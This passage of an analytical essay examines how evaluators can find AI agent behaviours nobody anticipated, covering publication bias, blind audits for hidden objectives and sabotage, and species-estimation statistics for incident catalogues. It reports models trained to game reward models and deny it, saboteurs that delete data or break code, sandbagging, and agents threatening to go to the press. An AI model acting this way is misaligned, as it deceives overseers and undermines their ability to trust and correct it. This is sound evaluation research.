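| *Emergence World* | Acts on a preset list | Counts of those acts | Automatic records | At most the instance |
| Hugging Face | Hacking ability | A shared message board and a real attack | The victim disclosed a break-in | The instance, and its scale |

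The last column depends heavily on judgment, and someone using coarser categories would call nothing in it new. The column on noticing depends less on judgment. In several cases, people noticed the behavior because it reached someone outside the experiment, such as an acquaintance or a company under attack. Altmann's warning about conspicuous animals applies here, because an agent that emails strangers will eventually annoy one of them, but nobody may ever notice one that misreports its progress in a private file.

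### The runs nobody writes about

All of these cases became known because somebody thought they were worth describing. If a group watches six agents for two weeks and the agents answer their email competently, the group won't publish a paper about it and probably won't write a blog post either.

Selective publication can badly distort the overall picture. Suppose 200 groups each watch some agents for two weeks, and ten of the groups see something striking. Eight of those ten publish, as do ten of the 190 groups that saw nothing unusual. Eight of the eighteen published reports, or 44%, then describe striking behavior, although only 5% of all the groups saw any. Readers can't correct for this without knowing how many groups didn't publish, and nobody keeps a record of the studies that found nothing unusual.

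Selection distorts any impression of how often agents misbehave. It also affects which kinds of behavior people hear about, since a dull new behavior may get less attention than an AI pleading for help because it is trapped. It doesn't undermine a sound report of a single case.

*Agents of Chaos* also reports a mundane finding, that its agents almost never scheduled their own work, even when told to act autonomously. OpenClaw agents have this ability, and Shapira and colleagues were surprised that theirs asked people for detailed instructions instead. Faulty scheduling software may explain some of this early on, but the group reports in the first version of the paper that the pattern continued after an upgrade. For predicting what agents will do when left alone, this finding should be at least as informative as the email client case, but it appears in the description of the setup and not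 among the sixteen case studies.

Selection can also leave out exciting behavior. According to Futurism, one agent in the same study searched the web to find out who ran the lab, and another threatened to go to the press about what people were asking it to do. None of the sixteen case studies is about the threat. The researchers may have had good reasons to omit it, such as doubts about what prompted it, but the published cases cover only some of the surprises.

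*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes an uneventful run in which one agent spent about ten weeks designing image-recognition models and tested around a hundred ideas. The agent tended to make small, safe changes, which Safdar and Saadeldin attribute mostly to their own rule that it should keep a change only if the result improved. They list every human intervention, including a correction to stop the agent from repeatedly checking whether its jobs had finished, and describe their findings as "scoped observations" from a single run. Without reports of ordinary runs like this one, it is hard to say how unusual the striking cases are.

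Investigators could reduce the problem with little effort. A group could announce the number of agents and the planned hours before an observation period starts, and promise a short report whatever happens. It could also publish a few randomly chosen days in full alongside the highlights. The AI Village already makes something like this possible, because its public record includes the days when the agents mostly filled in spreadsheets. A reader could pick ten days at random from that record and compare them with the days that made the news.

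## How often open-ended searches find behaviors known to be there

Measuring how many behaviors investigators miss requires knowing beforehand which ones are there, so a list of published discoveries isn't enough. In a blind audit, researchers train a model to have a particular behavior, then ask other people or other models to find it without telling them what it is. The success rate partly answers the evaluator's earlier question of how often an agent with an undescribed behavior would pass her tests.

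### Four teams and one hidden objective

The best-known blind audit with human investigators is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues. Their model aimed for high scores from reward models, which are programs that rate a model's answers during training. They trained it on invented documents about the quirks of reward models, which supposedly rate recipes higher when they include chocolate, for example. They then trained it to exploit some of these quirks, and it began exploiting others it had only read about. They also trained it not to admit what it was doing.

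Four teams searched the model for anything worrying, without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. Three of them, which had the model's weights and training data, found the objective. Between them, they searched the data, manipulated conversations so that the model revealed signs of its objective, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into pieces that people can try to label. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages, did not find the objective.

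One team is too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill. But the result fits a later exercise by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, in which this kind of access was not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming. Most outsiders who study commercial models have no more access than the fourth team did.

Three successes in four attempts are also compatible with a true success rate from about 20% to 99%. The teams can't improve the estimate by trying again, because they now know the answer.

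### Replacing the teams with agents

An AI agent can repeat an audit from scratch as often as researchers like. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, Anthropic gave the same hidden-objective model to an investigator agent that could chat with it, search its training data and inspect its internal activity. The agent found the objective in 13% of runs. It tended to stick to an early idea, so Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

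The improvement is smaller than it looks. If each run had an independent 13% chance of success, then

P(at least one of n runs succeeds) = 1 − 0.87ⁿ

This is already 43% for four runs and 75% for ten. Perhaps the runs pursued the same wrong ideas, or perhaps some found the objective but it was lost among the wrong answers when their findings were combined. Anthropic also warns that it developed the agent on the same model it used for the test, so the rates may not hold for other models.

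A second agent searched broadly instead of deeply, holding hundreds of short conversations with each model. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviors, but a person had to review the many possibly concerning transcripts it produced. It also found the "spiritual bliss" conversations in Claude Opus 4, a behavior that nobody had planted.

Anthropic's third agent starts with a description of a behavior and builds a test for it. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models with the behavior from models without it. The three tasks are too different for a precise comparison, but an agent seems to do much better when told what to look for, as the radiologists did with brain lesions.

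### Fourteen behaviors in 56 models

A success rate measured on one hidden objective may not hold for others, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 behaviors, each in four versions of the same model. Some are obvious, such as flattering every user. Others appear only in certain conversations, such as slightly favoring Russia's interests when discussing policy, or giving only praise to people who work at Anthropic.

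The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it submitted ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any matched. It audited each model 16 times with each set of tools.

| What the investigator could use | Audits that found the behavior |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper that writes many scraps of text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
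| Chat, plus transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a way of pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The last tool did harm because it led models to produce false confessions of faults, and the investigator spent its time on those. The helper worked largely because it wrote scraps of text that the investigator could have written itself but usually didn't. When the investigator had to write them, it never used the tool in two thirds of its runs, and its success rate stayed at about 35%.

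Audit success depended as much on how the researchers had planted a behavior as on the tools. They trained half of the models on documents describing the behavior and half on conversations demonstrating it, then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. Averaged over the tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained with documents and the weaker method, but 22.2% of the time on models trained with demonstrations and the stronger one. On this harder group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than about two percentage points. Both groups had the same 14 behaviors, so a success rate from one of these exercises depends heavily on how researchers trained the behavior into the model.

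#### Seeing the evidence and missing the behavior

Investigators sometimes had the evidence but didn't recognize it. One model had a planted tendency to become drastically more peppy as a conversation went on. Summaries of its conversations described the rising enthusiasm, but investigators took it for sycophancy, a well-known tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers the tests expected. One tool showed internal activity related to competitive programming, but the investigators followed up with generic questions about puzzles and code.

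The students in Bruner and Postman's experiment made a similar mistake when they called black hearts spades, a more familiar category that nearly fit. Anyone reading transcripts for new behaviors should expect to make this mistake too, which is a good reason to write down what the agent did before categorizing it.

The scoring also gives no credit for finding real faults that nobody planted, which is the kind of discovery that open-ended observation is supposed to make. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks that the model had before they trained it, so an investigator might report one of those. The audit still counted as a failure unless the investigator also guessed the planted behavior, which is a reasonable rule for comparing tools.

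### What Petri leaves out

Anthropic released Petri because the number and complexity of possible behaviors far exceed what people can test by hand. Someone first writes a seed instruction, a short description of a scenario. An auditing model turns the seed into a long conversation with the model under test, and another model scores the transcript on a set of dimensions. The conversation is open-ended, but the seeds and dimensions are fixed beforehand.

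*AuditBench* ran Petri's 106 default seeds on each model and kept the 50 transcripts that scored highest for being concerning and bizarre. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the default seeds cover a fairly narrow range of situations, mostly high-stakes opportunities for sabotage, and that their designers never meant them to cover everything. A mild behavior can also occur in a transcript that scores too low to be kept.

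Petri's transcripts helped investigators identify some behaviors but made them less likely to identify others. Investigators with the transcripts identified the model's tendency to agree with mistaken users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 for those with only chat. But they identified its excessive concern for animal welfare in only 37 audits, compared with 60. Investigators who read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those with only chat. In half of those runs, they devoted their questions to ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which investigators without Petri rarely raised. Students who had three hypotheses to test were less likely to see the gorilla in their data, and these investigators seem to have had a similar problem.

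Users can fill particular gaps by writing their own seeds and dimensions, but somebody has to think of each one, unless a dimension is very general. "Bizarre" is the most useful general dimension because a judge can apply it to a behavior that has no name.

### Three saboteurs and two harmless models

The bizarreness score proved useful in an audit Anthropic ran of its own methods. Anthropic uses Claude to help build later versions of Claude, so a model that wanted to sabotage the company would have many chances. The company has argued that its current models are unlikely to do this, partly because audits before each release found no sign of it. That argument depends on the audits being able to detect such a model.

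*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) tested whether an audit could identify the saboteurs among five models. Three had been trained to sabotage work for Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and the other two were harmless. An automated auditor based on Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts per model from about 700 seeds. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in real audits, had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

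He got all five right, a result with a 1 in 32 chance if he had tossed a coin for each model. He gave each saboteur a probability above 97% of trying to harm Anthropic, and each harmless model a probability below 50%.

The automated auditor exposed only one of the three saboteurs on its own. It had found good evidence against the other two, including statements of their intent, and had nearly always described and scored individual transcripts correctly. It lost this evidence when it condensed thousands of transcripts into one report and a few averages. In an invented example, if 20 of 2,100 transcripts scored 10 for sabotage instead of 2, the average would rise by less than 0.08, which nobody would notice among models that were all somewhat erratic. Bowman found most of the evidence by opening the transcripts with the highest scores, and many of the best examples had scored highly for unprompted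 bizarre behavior.

The audit was easy in some respects. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide from auditors, and they sometimes acted so blatantly that a single transcript was enough to identify them. Treutlein and colleagues say that a model would be much harder to catch if its sabotage looked like honest mistakes, or if it behaved well whenever it recognized an audit. But the two harmless models were less well behaved than the versions of Claude that Anthropic sells, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out.

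It was also less blind than the audit with four teams. Bowman did not know which models were saboteurs, but he knew he was looking for sabotage, and one of the automated scores was for sabotaging Anthropic. His success is therefore good evidence that the audit can find an overt behavior that has already been described, but very little evidence about whether it can find behaviors that nobody has described.

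### Software testers with and without a script

Software engineers have compared the two ways of searching more directly. In scripted testing, a tester writes down each test and its expected result before running it. In exploratory testing, she makes up each test as she goes, using what she learned from the last one.

In 2007 Juha Itkonen and colleagues had 79 students in Helsinki test jEdit, a text editor with both genuine faults and faults the researchers had planted. Each student tested one set of features with a script and another without. *Are Test Cases Needed?* (Itkonen and Mäntylä, 2013) describes that experiment and repeats it with 51 new students. *An experiment on the effectiveness and efficiency of exploratory testing* (Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues, 2014) used the same editor but assigned each person to only one method.

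| | First experiment (2007) | Itkonen and Mäntylä | Afzal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 79 students | 51 students | 46 students and 24 professionals |
| Time for testing | 90 minutes | No strict limit | 90 minutes, including writing the script |
| Faults found | No significant difference | No significant difference | 292 exploratory, 64 scripted |
| False reports | More with a script | More with a script | No significant difference |

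The third experiment's results seem to contradict those of the other two because the question was different. In 2007 the students wrote their scripts before the session and spent all 90 minutes testing. Afzal and colleagues had the scripted group write and run its tests within the same 90 minutes. Their exploratory testers found an average of 8.3 faults each and their scripted testers 1.8, and the time spent writing probably explains much of that gap. Itkonen and Mäntylä had correctly suggested that time pressure would hurt scripted testing more.

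Which comparison matters depends on how often a developer will use the script. A developer who wants to look at a new agent only once is in the same position as the people in the third experiment and would do better to explore. But if the developer will run the same tests on every new model, they only have to write them once, and a script makes comparing models much easier.

The exploratory testers also seem to have found different faults. They found 30 faults that appear only when a tester combines three or more inputs, which was 10% of all the faults they found. Scripted testers found 2, or 3% of their total. But the first experiment showed no significant difference in how hard the faults were to detect, so the shortage of time may also explain this result.

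Even the exploratory testers found, on average, no more than about a third of the faults in the editor, which contained 25 planted faults and an unknown number of genuine ones. Earlier experiments on software testing suggest that adding another person uncovers more faults than adding another technique. The same may be true of reading transcripts, but none of these experiments tested that.

The comparison with AI agents has a serious weakness, because there is nothing like a complete user's guide for an agent. Every tester had the relevant chapters of the user's guide, which described how the editor should behave, and could report anything that differed from it. The testers therefore seldom had to decide whether something they had never imagined was a fault.

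### Reading more transcripts than people can

Some evaluators still read agents' records by hand. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, examined 900 runs of three models on office tasks such as querying a database. He started without categories and noted patterns as they came up. When he saw a new pattern in one model, he checked for it in the runs he had already read from the others. He found four recurring failures, including one in which models replace something missing with a plausible substitute. The App Store agent's made-up phone number would fit that description well.

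The 900 runs were one eighth of those available, chosen at random. For each model and task, Roig read 30 of about 240 runs. If a behavior occurred in five of the 240, there was about an even chance that the 30 he read included at least one instance, and he could still have missed it.

Kapoor and colleagues write that the analysis of logs from long agent runs "can never be considered complete", and give two reasons. First, the transcripts from long tasks can run to hundreds of millions of tokens. At 250 words a minute and three quarters of a word per token, one person would need about 5,000 hours to read 100 million tokens. Second, agents behave in complicated ways, so no round of analysis is guaranteed to find every noteworthy behavior or error.

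A program that reads quickly solves the first problem but not the second. Kapoor and colleagues contrast these logs with benchmarks, where someone has defined success beforehand and a program can check for it. A program can also finish searching a log for a listed behavior, even if it searches imperfectly. A search for everything noteworthy has no such end point, because a later reader may have a new idea of what is worth noting.

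#### Grouping without a list

Some tools try to organize records without a fixed list of categories. Anthropic built Clio to study how people use Claude. In Clio, a model summarizes each conversation, software groups summaries with similar meanings, and a model names each group. Docent, from the nonprofit lab Transluce, lets users ask questions about agent transcripts in ordinary language, such as whether the agent did anything strange. A model reads the transcripts, returns passages that seem relevant, and can sort them into groups.

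Neither design requires anyone to name the behavior first, but both can still miss it. If the summary of a long run leaves out the phone number, later grouping can't recover it. Grouping also works best for frequent behaviors, because a single odd event doesn't form a group. Clio leaves out very small groups to protect users' privacy. In the audit of the saboteurs, the summaries of single transcripts were mostly right, and information was lost at the next stage. A team using tools like these should therefore be able to trace each group back to the original records, and should read some of the records that fit no group.

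#### Language models and the gorilla

The gorilla dataset is a small test of whether an AI model will notice something it wasn't asked about. *Your AI can't see gorillas* (2025) gave the data to ChatGPT 4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet without any hypotheses to test. Both drew the graph that contains the gorilla, then reported averages and correlations without mentioning the shape.

The models did better when the experimenter uploaded the graph as a picture. ChatGPT then remarked on an "artistic pattern", and Claude said the points formed curves and bands that looked artificial, but neither recognized a gorilla. In *OpenAI vs the gorilla dataset*, another of OpenAI's tools also drew the graph without comment and reported a highly significant difference in body mass index between men and women.

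These models missed the gorilla even though they had no list of hypotheses to distract them. Removing the list is evidently not enough if a model writes code to draw a graph and never looks at the result. In the same way, a program can compute twenty statistics about a transcript without reading it.

A model may examine the evidence of a behavior and still miss it. Posit, a data analysis software company, found that language models can read graphs fairly accurately but have trouble when a graph conflicts with their expectations. A model that expects agents to be honest might have the same trouble with a false entry in a form.

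The gorilla tests consist of only a few conversations with models that are well out of date, so they don't show what a current model would miss. They would be easy to repeat, but the dataset is famous enough that a newer model may recognize it from its training. A better version would use a new picture, or a set of transcripts with an odd behavior planted in some of them.

### How planted behaviors differ from natural ones

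Developers want to know what a clean audit says about a real model. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency nobody has described, and assume that the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds such tendencies with probability d, then after a clean result

P(tendency | clean) = 0.2 × (1 − d) / (0.2 × (1 − d) + 0.8)

| Chance that the audit finds it | Remaining chance after a clean audit |
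|---|---|
| 97% | 0.7% |
| 58%, as with the best tool in *AuditBench* | 9.5% |
| 22%, as with its hardest group of models | 16% |
| 0% | 20% |

A clean audit can therefore be very reassuring or nearly worthless, depending on d. Blind audits provide a value for d, but only for planted behaviors, which Anthropic acknowledges may be unrepresentative of those in real models. In 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, criticized the use of this inference to conclude that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had no unknown risky propensities.

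In Anthropic's published reasoning about the three saboteurs, Treutlein and colleagues conclude only that the audit would probably notice if current Claude models were *overtly* trying to sabotage the company. Their experiment supports that conclusion, but it didn't test tendencies that are subtle, that the model hides, or that no auditor has thought of. Concluding that there are "no unknown risky propensities" would require a similar success rate for those tendencies.

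Planted behaviors are probably easier to find, in some ways, than natural ones, which emerge from ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow thing changes a small and readable part of its internal activity, whereas a natural behavior may be spread more widely. Planting can also leave traces of the training material. When investigators made one of their models write the user's side of the conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which exposed its habit of praising them. A natural habit might leave no such clue. The investigators also knew there was something to find, which gave them a reason to keep looking that a real auditor may not have.

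In other ways planted behaviors may be harder to find. The researchers trained their models to deny them, while many natural behaviors, such as the "spiritual bliss" conversations, aren't concealed. The success rates in *AuditBench* also come from a small model working briefly and alone, so a company that spends weeks on an audit should do better. No one can calculate the net effect of these differences, and their size may vary from one behavior to the next.

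However well researchers hide a planted behavior, it differs from an unforeseen one because they had to describe it in order to plant it. Each of the 14 behaviors in *AuditBench* can be described in a sentence or two. The investigator has to produce a matching description, and it learned its concepts from much the same writing as the people who chose the behaviors. Blind audits therefore test whether an investigator will think of an idea that is already available, and provide much less evidence about whether it could form a new one.

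Researchers could get closer by using behaviors that surprised the people who first saw them. For example, they could give the model that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code to investigators who have never heard of the result, and count how many discover its emergent misalignment. Such people would be hard to find, and such an AI investigator even harder, because any recent model may have been trained on the paper.

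## What a period of observation can say about behaviors not yet seen

A team that observes an ordinary agent, with no deliberately planted behaviors, can't count the behaviors it has missed, but its records contain some evidence about them. A common behavior would probably have appeared within a few hundred runs. If many of the observed behaviors appeared only once, there are probably others the team hasn't seen. Statisticians have formulas for both inferences, but several of the assumptions behind them don't hold for agents.

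### Three hundred clean runs

Suppose an agent shows some behavior in a fraction p of its runs. The behavior is absent from one run with probability 1 − p, and from n independent runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

P(at least one case in n runs) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table compares a test of 300 runs with a million runs in everyday use.

| True rate | Chance that 300 runs show it | Expected cases in a million runs |
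|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 100 |

A developer could run the test, see nothing, and then hear from a hundred unhappy customers.

The same formula gives an upper limit on the rate after a clean test. The limit is the rate at which a clean test would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

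p ≈ 3 / n

If a behavior doesn't appear in 300 runs, its rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is about three divided by the number of runs. A rate of 1% would still mean 10,000 cases in a million runs. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 runs without a case.

The rule also assumes that readers notice the behavior whenever it occurs. If they notice it in only a fraction s of the transcripts that contain it, the limit rises to 3 / (n × s). For example, if readers notice it one time in five, the limit after 300 apparently clean transcripts is 5% instead of 1%.

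This reasoning applies even to a behavior nobody named beforehand, as long as readers would have recognized it when they saw it. But the rule gives an upper limit on the rate of only one behavior at a time. If an agent has a hundred different odd behaviors, each in 1% of runs, then each has a 5% chance of not appearing in 300 runs, and about five will not appear. Roughly one future run in twenty will then contain a behavior the team has never seen. An upper limit on the combined rate of all unseen behaviors needs a different calculation.

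### The chance that the next incident is new

The calculation comes from wartime codebreaking. Good published it in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (1953) and credited Alan Turing, with whom he had worked at Bletchley Park. Good writes about catching animals of various species, and points out that if a species turns up only a few times, its share of the catch is a poor estimate of its share of the population. One reason is that the shares in the catch add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for species that nobody has caught.

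Imagine that a team has collected 400 incidents from an agent's transcripts and sorted them into 22 kinds. Eight kinds occurred once and four occurred twice. Now take one incident out at random and ask whether its kind appears among the other 399. It doesn't if the incident was the only one of its kind, which is true of 8 of the 400. So an incident is new, compared with the rest, 2% of the time, and the next one should be new about as often. With f₁ for the number of kinds seen exactly once,

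P(the next incident is of a new kind) ≈ f₁ / n = 8 / 400 = 2%

This is the Good–Turing estimate. The team can expect to collect about 50 more incidents before it finds a new kind. If the 400 incidents came from 10,000 runs, a million similar runs would produce about 40,000 incidents, and about 800 of those would be of kinds not on the team's list.

The calculation does not use a description of the missing kinds or assume how many there are. In this limited sense, researchers can use statistics to learn something about unknown unknowns.

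### At least how many kinds

That 2% could consist of one missing kind or a hundred very rare ones. The statistician Anne Chao devised a method, which ecologists call Chao1, for putting a lower limit on the number of missing kinds. *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* (Chao and Colwell, 2017) describes a related limit she derived in 1987 for estimating the size of an animal population from repeated captures.

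The idea is easiest to follow if all the rare kinds are equally likely. Let λ be the average number of times each would appear in a sample of this size. For rare events, the number of kinds seen once should be λ times the number never seen, and the number seen twice should be λ/2 times the number seen once. The team saw eight kinds once and four twice, so λ/2 is one half and λ is 1. The number never seen should therefore be about eight, the same as the number seen once.

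With f₀ for the number of kinds never seen and f₂ for the number seen twice, the general formula is

f₀ ≥ ((n − 1) / n) × f₁² / (2 × f₂) = (399 / 400) × 64 / 8 ≈ 8

So there are at least about 30 kinds in all. This is a lower bound because real kinds are not equally likely. An extremely rare kind adds one to the number never seen but hardly affects the number seen once or twice, so the true total can be much higher. Bintz proves the inequality for the expected counts in *Deriving the Chao1 estimator for species richness*, so it holds on average but can fail for a particular sample.

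The estimate is also rather sensitive to small changes in the counts. If one of the eight kinds seen once had been seen twice, there would be seven kinds seen once and five seen twice, and the lower limit would be about 27. If one of the four kinds seen twice had instead been seen three times, the lower limit would be about 33.

In the example, the list covers about 98% of incidents but no more than about three quarters of the kinds. The first figure is useful to a developer who wants to know what to expect in an ordinary week. But neither formula takes severity into account, and one of the eight or more missing kinds could be as serious as deleting the customer's database.

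### Ants, warblers and Gregorian chant

Ethologists used this kind of reasoning in the 1970s to decide when an ethogram was complete. Fagen and Goldman, who published their full method in 1977, counted how many behaviors an observer had seen once, twice and so on. They fitted a smooth curve to those counts and used it to estimate how many behaviors the observer had not yet seen.

Wilson and Fagen, in *On the Estimation of Total Behavioral Repertories in Ants*, applied an early version to a small ant kept in glass tubes under a microscope. In 51 hours they recorded 1,962 acts by workers and sorted them into 27 kinds. The curve gave an estimated total of 29 kinds, with a 95% confidence interval from 27 to 35, and the unseen kinds were estimated to make up about 0.05% of all acts. The Good–Turing formula would have given zero for that share, because even the rarest behavior, carrying a live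 nestmate, had occurred about three times.

Studies of primates had sometimes taken more than a thousand hours. Wilson and Fagen thought ants were easier to study because ants do everything they do fairly often, perhaps because a small brain has no room for responses it seldom uses. An agent with a command line and an email account probably has many more rare behaviors than an ant. Wilson and Fagen's shortest record is a better guide to what a small study of agents can expect. They watched one abnormal ant, part male and part worker, for six hours and saw 45 acts of 4 kinds. They estimated that the ant had 7 kinds of behavior in total, with an interval from 4 to 27.

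A second biologist's results can serve as a rough check on such estimates. According to AntWiki's *Ethogram Wilson 1976*, Wilson later saw 38 kinds of act among the small workers of another ant species and estimated that there were 42. AntWiki's *Ethogram Cole 1980* reports that the second biologist recorded about 50% more acts in the same species and saw only 31 kinds, but estimated that there were 40. The two estimates are close, but this is good evidence only if both researchers divided the ants' behavior into kinds in the same way.

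Bird song repertoires are harder to estimate because a bird can have a great many phrases. In *Male song of the Aquatic Warbler, a promiscuous bird without paternal care*, 23 males used an average of about 48 types of phrase in their first 100 phrases and 83 in their first 200. The Chao1 estimate of the average male's full repertoire was about 150. Botero, Mudge and colleagues (2008) tested common methods on simulated repertoires of known size in *How Reliable are the Methods for Estimating Repertoire Size?*, and the estimates were often no more accurate than a simple count. Harris (2016) describes earlier tests as inconsistent, since one found a similar method accurate after only 15 songs.

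Researchers can check an estimate of how many kinds remain unseen by continuing to collect data. In *Knowing when to stop*, Hajič and Moss (2025) used Chao1 on catalogues of Gregorian chant and found that the catalogues contained at most 50% to 80% of the chants in the major genres. About 5% of the chants in sources indexed between 1993 and 2020 were new, and that share stayed steady. It should have fallen if the catalogues were nearly complete, so the real coverage may be well below those upper limits. A team that studies agents could track the same share for behaviors, and would have reason to distrust a low estimate of the number of missing kinds if new ones kept appearing at the same rate.

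Some teams only need to decide whether to watch for another week. *Using a behaviour discovery curve to predict optimal observation time* describes a simpler method, based on 31 captive red pandas that researchers watched for 30 hours each. The method fits a logarithmic curve to the number of behaviors seen so far and predicts how many more a longer watch would reveal. The curve predicts the same number of new behaviors each time the hours double, so it never levels off and can't estimate the total number of behaviors.

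### A week of fuzzing

Software testers have a problem much like the agent evaluator's. A fuzzer is a program that generates huge numbers of semi-random inputs and tries them on other software to see whether any cause a crash. If none do, the tester has learned something, but it has been hard to say how much. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, proposed treating each input as an animal and each path an input takes through the program's code as a species.

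His main example is a week of fuzzing on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used library for reading image files.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths taken once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths taken twice | 70 | 42 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated share of paths already found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

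None of the inputs crashed the program. Böhme counts a crash as a new species, so the chance of finding a new path is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes a fault of the kind he was looking for. Evaluators can reason the same way that if there is a 2% chance that the next incident is of a new kind, there is at most a 2% chance that it is of a new and harmful kind. This limit will be well above the actual chance if most new kinds of incident are harmless, but evaluators don't have to define harm in advance to use it.

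The example also shows how the method can go wrong. After 12 hours the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, an estimated 77.6% of the total, which implies about 6,400 in all. After a week it had found 5,392, and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408. The earlier estimate was therefore about a thousand paths too high, although the formula is supposed to give a lower limit. In another example, Böhme predicted after ten minutes that the fuzzer would have executed 71.7% of the program's statements by the fifteenth minute, but it had executed 83.3%.

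Böhme attributes the second error to how the fuzzer searches. It builds on inputs that have already led somewhere new, so it doesn't sample at random, and one lucky input can give it access to a whole region of the program. This may also help explain the overshoot. He still found that the estimates became more accurate as fuzzing continued, across six programs and more than eight months of machine time.

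People who probe agents also adapt as they search, rewording an approach that fails and trying variations on one that works. The incidents they find can be used to estimate how soon they would find something new by probing in the same way, but not what ordinary users will see.

Published lists of incidents are an even worse basis for these estimates. The eleven main case studies in *Agents of Chaos* are nearly all different. If each counts as its own kind, the Good–Turing estimate is 11/11, which would make the next incident certain to be new. Roig read 900 runs and reported four recurring failures. None of those happened only once, so the same formula gives zero, which would mean that nothing new remains. Both answers are absurd because they come from what the researchers chose to report. The formulas require every incident, including repeats and those that happened only once.

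A very small sample can produce the second mistake without any selection. *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (2025) applies these estimates to the event logs of business software and warns that a small sample may look complete because it happens to contain no kind seen exactly once.

### How agents break the assumptions

#### Runs that affect one another

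The formulas treat each run as independent. But agents that share a memory, a chat channel or a file can copy one another, so one agent's odd behavior may show up in fifty runs. Suppose 300 runs come in 30 groups of ten, and the agents in each group read the same notes, so that either all of them show a behavior or none do. The team then has only 30 independent observations. If the behavior never appears, the team can put its rate below about 10%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent runs would support.

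Copying also makes a catalogue look more complete than it is. If an agent invents a contact detail and then repeats it eleven times, one invention becomes twelve incidents. The repeats increase n in the Good–Turing formula without adding a kind. It is better to count the runs in which each kind appears. Ecologists use a version of Chao's formula called Chao2 for such counts. If agents influence one another across runs, the unit counted should be the whole group.

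#### Models and tools that change

If a behavior doesn't appear in 300 runs, the resulting limit on its rate applies to the model, scaffold and tools used in those runs. If developers pool 100 such runs from each of three versions, the rule of three puts the *average* rate below 1%, but the limit for any single version is 3%. The newest version usually matters most, and it may have had the fewest runs.

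Even the same model can behave differently in different settings. In *Social Organization in Leptothorax Ants*, Herbers used Fagen and Goldman's method on three colonies of one species. In 60 hours she recorded 3,145 observations of 46 worker behaviors, and the method estimated coverage above 99% for each colony's list. Yet each list lacked behaviors that the species was known to show. The missing behaviors were usually rare in the other colonies too, so the lists were not badly wrong. But one colony had no queen, so its workers could not have groomed or fed one, however long Herbers watched. Similarly, observing an agent that has no email account cannot show whether it would send spam if it had one.

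#### Behaviors that need a trigger

Some behaviors occur only in particular circumstances. Their rate is the share of runs that contain the trigger, multiplied by the chance of the behavior when it is present:

p = P(trigger) × P(behavior, given the trigger)

An agent might delete its logs half the time when it finds an expired password. If the password turns up in one test run in 10,000, then 300 test runs have a 1.5% chance of showing the deletion. If one run in 100 involves an expired password in real offices, a million runs will produce about 5,000 deletions. A deletion rate estimated from the test applies only where expired passwords are as rare as they were in the test.

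Wilson and Fagen knew that their own figures had this limit. In their tubes, male ants showed only two kinds of behavior in 65 acts, and the method estimated a total of 2, with an interval from 2 to 2. Males also fly out to mate, which they can't do in a glass tube. Wilson and Fagen suggested repeating the analysis in each context, and thought a short list of contexts would probably cover the rest of a worker's life: long foraging trips, disasters such as a flood or an invasion, moving to a new nest, and helping with the mating flights. They could be fairly confident of this because an ant spends most of its time in the same nest, but no such list exists for an agent that can open any website.

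Evaluators can do something similar for known triggers by sampling each one separately and weighting the results by how often it occurs in real use. This doesn't help with triggers nobody has thought of.

#### Whoever does the sorting

Both estimates depend on how finely people divide the incidents. Here are the same 400 as three people might sort them.

| Sorter | Kinds | Seen once | Seen twice | Chance that the next is new | Total, at least |
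|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 10 | 1 | 2 | 0.25% | 10 |
| The original | 22 | 8 | 4 | 2% | 30 |
| Fine | 50 | 20 | 8 | 5% | 75 |

None of these people has made a mistake, because each person's figure is an estimate of how soon that person will see something they would call new. Wilson and Fagen regarded this as essentially a problem of language and proposed working out which of one observer's categories correspond to which of another's. This is fairly easy with transcripts, because both people can sort the same incidents. They would still have to decide which figure to report, and it is probably most honest to give both.

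The one-off incidents need the most careful classification. Each of the eight counts as a separate kind only because somebody decided that it wasn't an odd example of another kind. If two of those decisions were wrong, the Good–Turing estimate falls from 2% to 1.5%, and Chao's lower limit falls from 30 kinds to about 24.

The estimates also cover only the kinds of behavior that these readers would have flagged, just as Böhme's cover only the inputs that his fuzzer can generate.

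### Agents that recognize a test

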